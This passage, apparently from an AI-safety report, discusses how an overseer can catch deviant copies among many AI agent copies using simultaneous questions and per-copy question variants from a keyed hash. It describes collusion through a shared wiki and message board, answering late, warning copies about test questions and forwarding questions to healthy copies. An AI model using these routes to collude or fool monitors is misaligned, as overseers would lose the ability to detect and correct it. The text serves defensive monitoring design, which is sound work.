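The overseer must send the question to every copy at the same moment (simultaneous issue) and collect the answers before any copy can read another's message. In Tan and colleagues' game, all copies took each step together but still colluded, because they could read the wiki before answering. To prevent this, the overseer can either set a very short deadline or cut off shared channels until the answers are in. An agent that suddenly loses its tools may suspect a test, so it is better to ask a question that copies normally answer without tools.

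The overseer also has to use a new question each round. Clearing the copies' memories would not make an old question safe to reuse, because messages about it could remain on a message board. On the repository board, an agent's messages remained even when a reset returned the agent to an earlier state.

Sending every copy the same question at once makes the answers easy to compare. But some copies will miss the deadline because they are busy or restarting. The overseer should test those copies later with a new question, or a deviant copy could escape detection by answering late. Ten thousand simultaneous requests also put an unusual load on the servers, which can change how they round numbers and make healthy copies' answers differ slightly more than usual.

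### A different variant for each copy

The overseer could instead give every copy its own version of the question, so that a leaked answer is wrong for everyone else. It needs to store only one secret seed. For copy *i* in round *r*, it computes

*vᵢ* = *H*(seed, *r*, *i*),

where *H* is a keyed hash, whose output nobody can predict without the seed. It then uses *vᵢ* to fill in the blanks in a question. For example, the question might be: "A shop has *a* boxes of *b* pens and gives away *c* pens. How many are left?"

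| Copy | *a*, *b*, *c* | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0017 | 38, 24, 15 | 897 |
| 0018 | 52, 17, 31 | 853 |
| 0019 | 45, 26, 12 | 1,158 |

If copy 0018 answers 897, which is the right answer for copy 0017, it probably took the answer from copy 0017. Tan and colleagues' random quiz answers work in the same way, since a copy is unlikely to give the right value unless it has read it. The range of possible answers must be large enough to make coincidental matches rare. With 10,000 copies and a million equally likely answers, a random wrong answer matches some other copy's right answer about 1% of the time.

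The operator must commit to the list of identifiers before the overseer chooses the seed. Otherwise, the operator could look at a copy's question and keep changing the copy's identifier until it got an easy question. If the overseer reveals the seed after a round so that others can check it, the overseer must choose a new seed for the next round.

Giving copies different versions of a question makes their answers harder to compare. As with any set of independent questions, the overseer must know the right answer to each version, and the versions may differ in difficulty. Suppose one version in ten is hard, and healthy copies fail 10% of the hard versions and 0.1% of the easy ones. About 109 of 10,000 healthy copies will fail, 100 of them on hard versions. If every copy had received the same hard question, about 1,000 would have failed, and the overseer would have realised that the question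 caused the failures.

The earlier compromise, which gives each random group of 100 copies its own question, also makes leaks less useful, since a leaked answer is right for only about 1% of the remaining copies. But a deviant copy that can search a message board may still find the answer to its exact question, which it could not do if no other copy had received that question.

Giving each copy its own variant of a question does not prevent every leak. A copy can still warn others that questions about boxes of pens are tests, so the seed should also choose among many kinds of question. A deviant copy can also forward its question to a healthy copy and return the answer it gets. The overseer can make this harder by using individual variants, sending them all at the same time, and setting a deadline too short for the healthy copy to reply.
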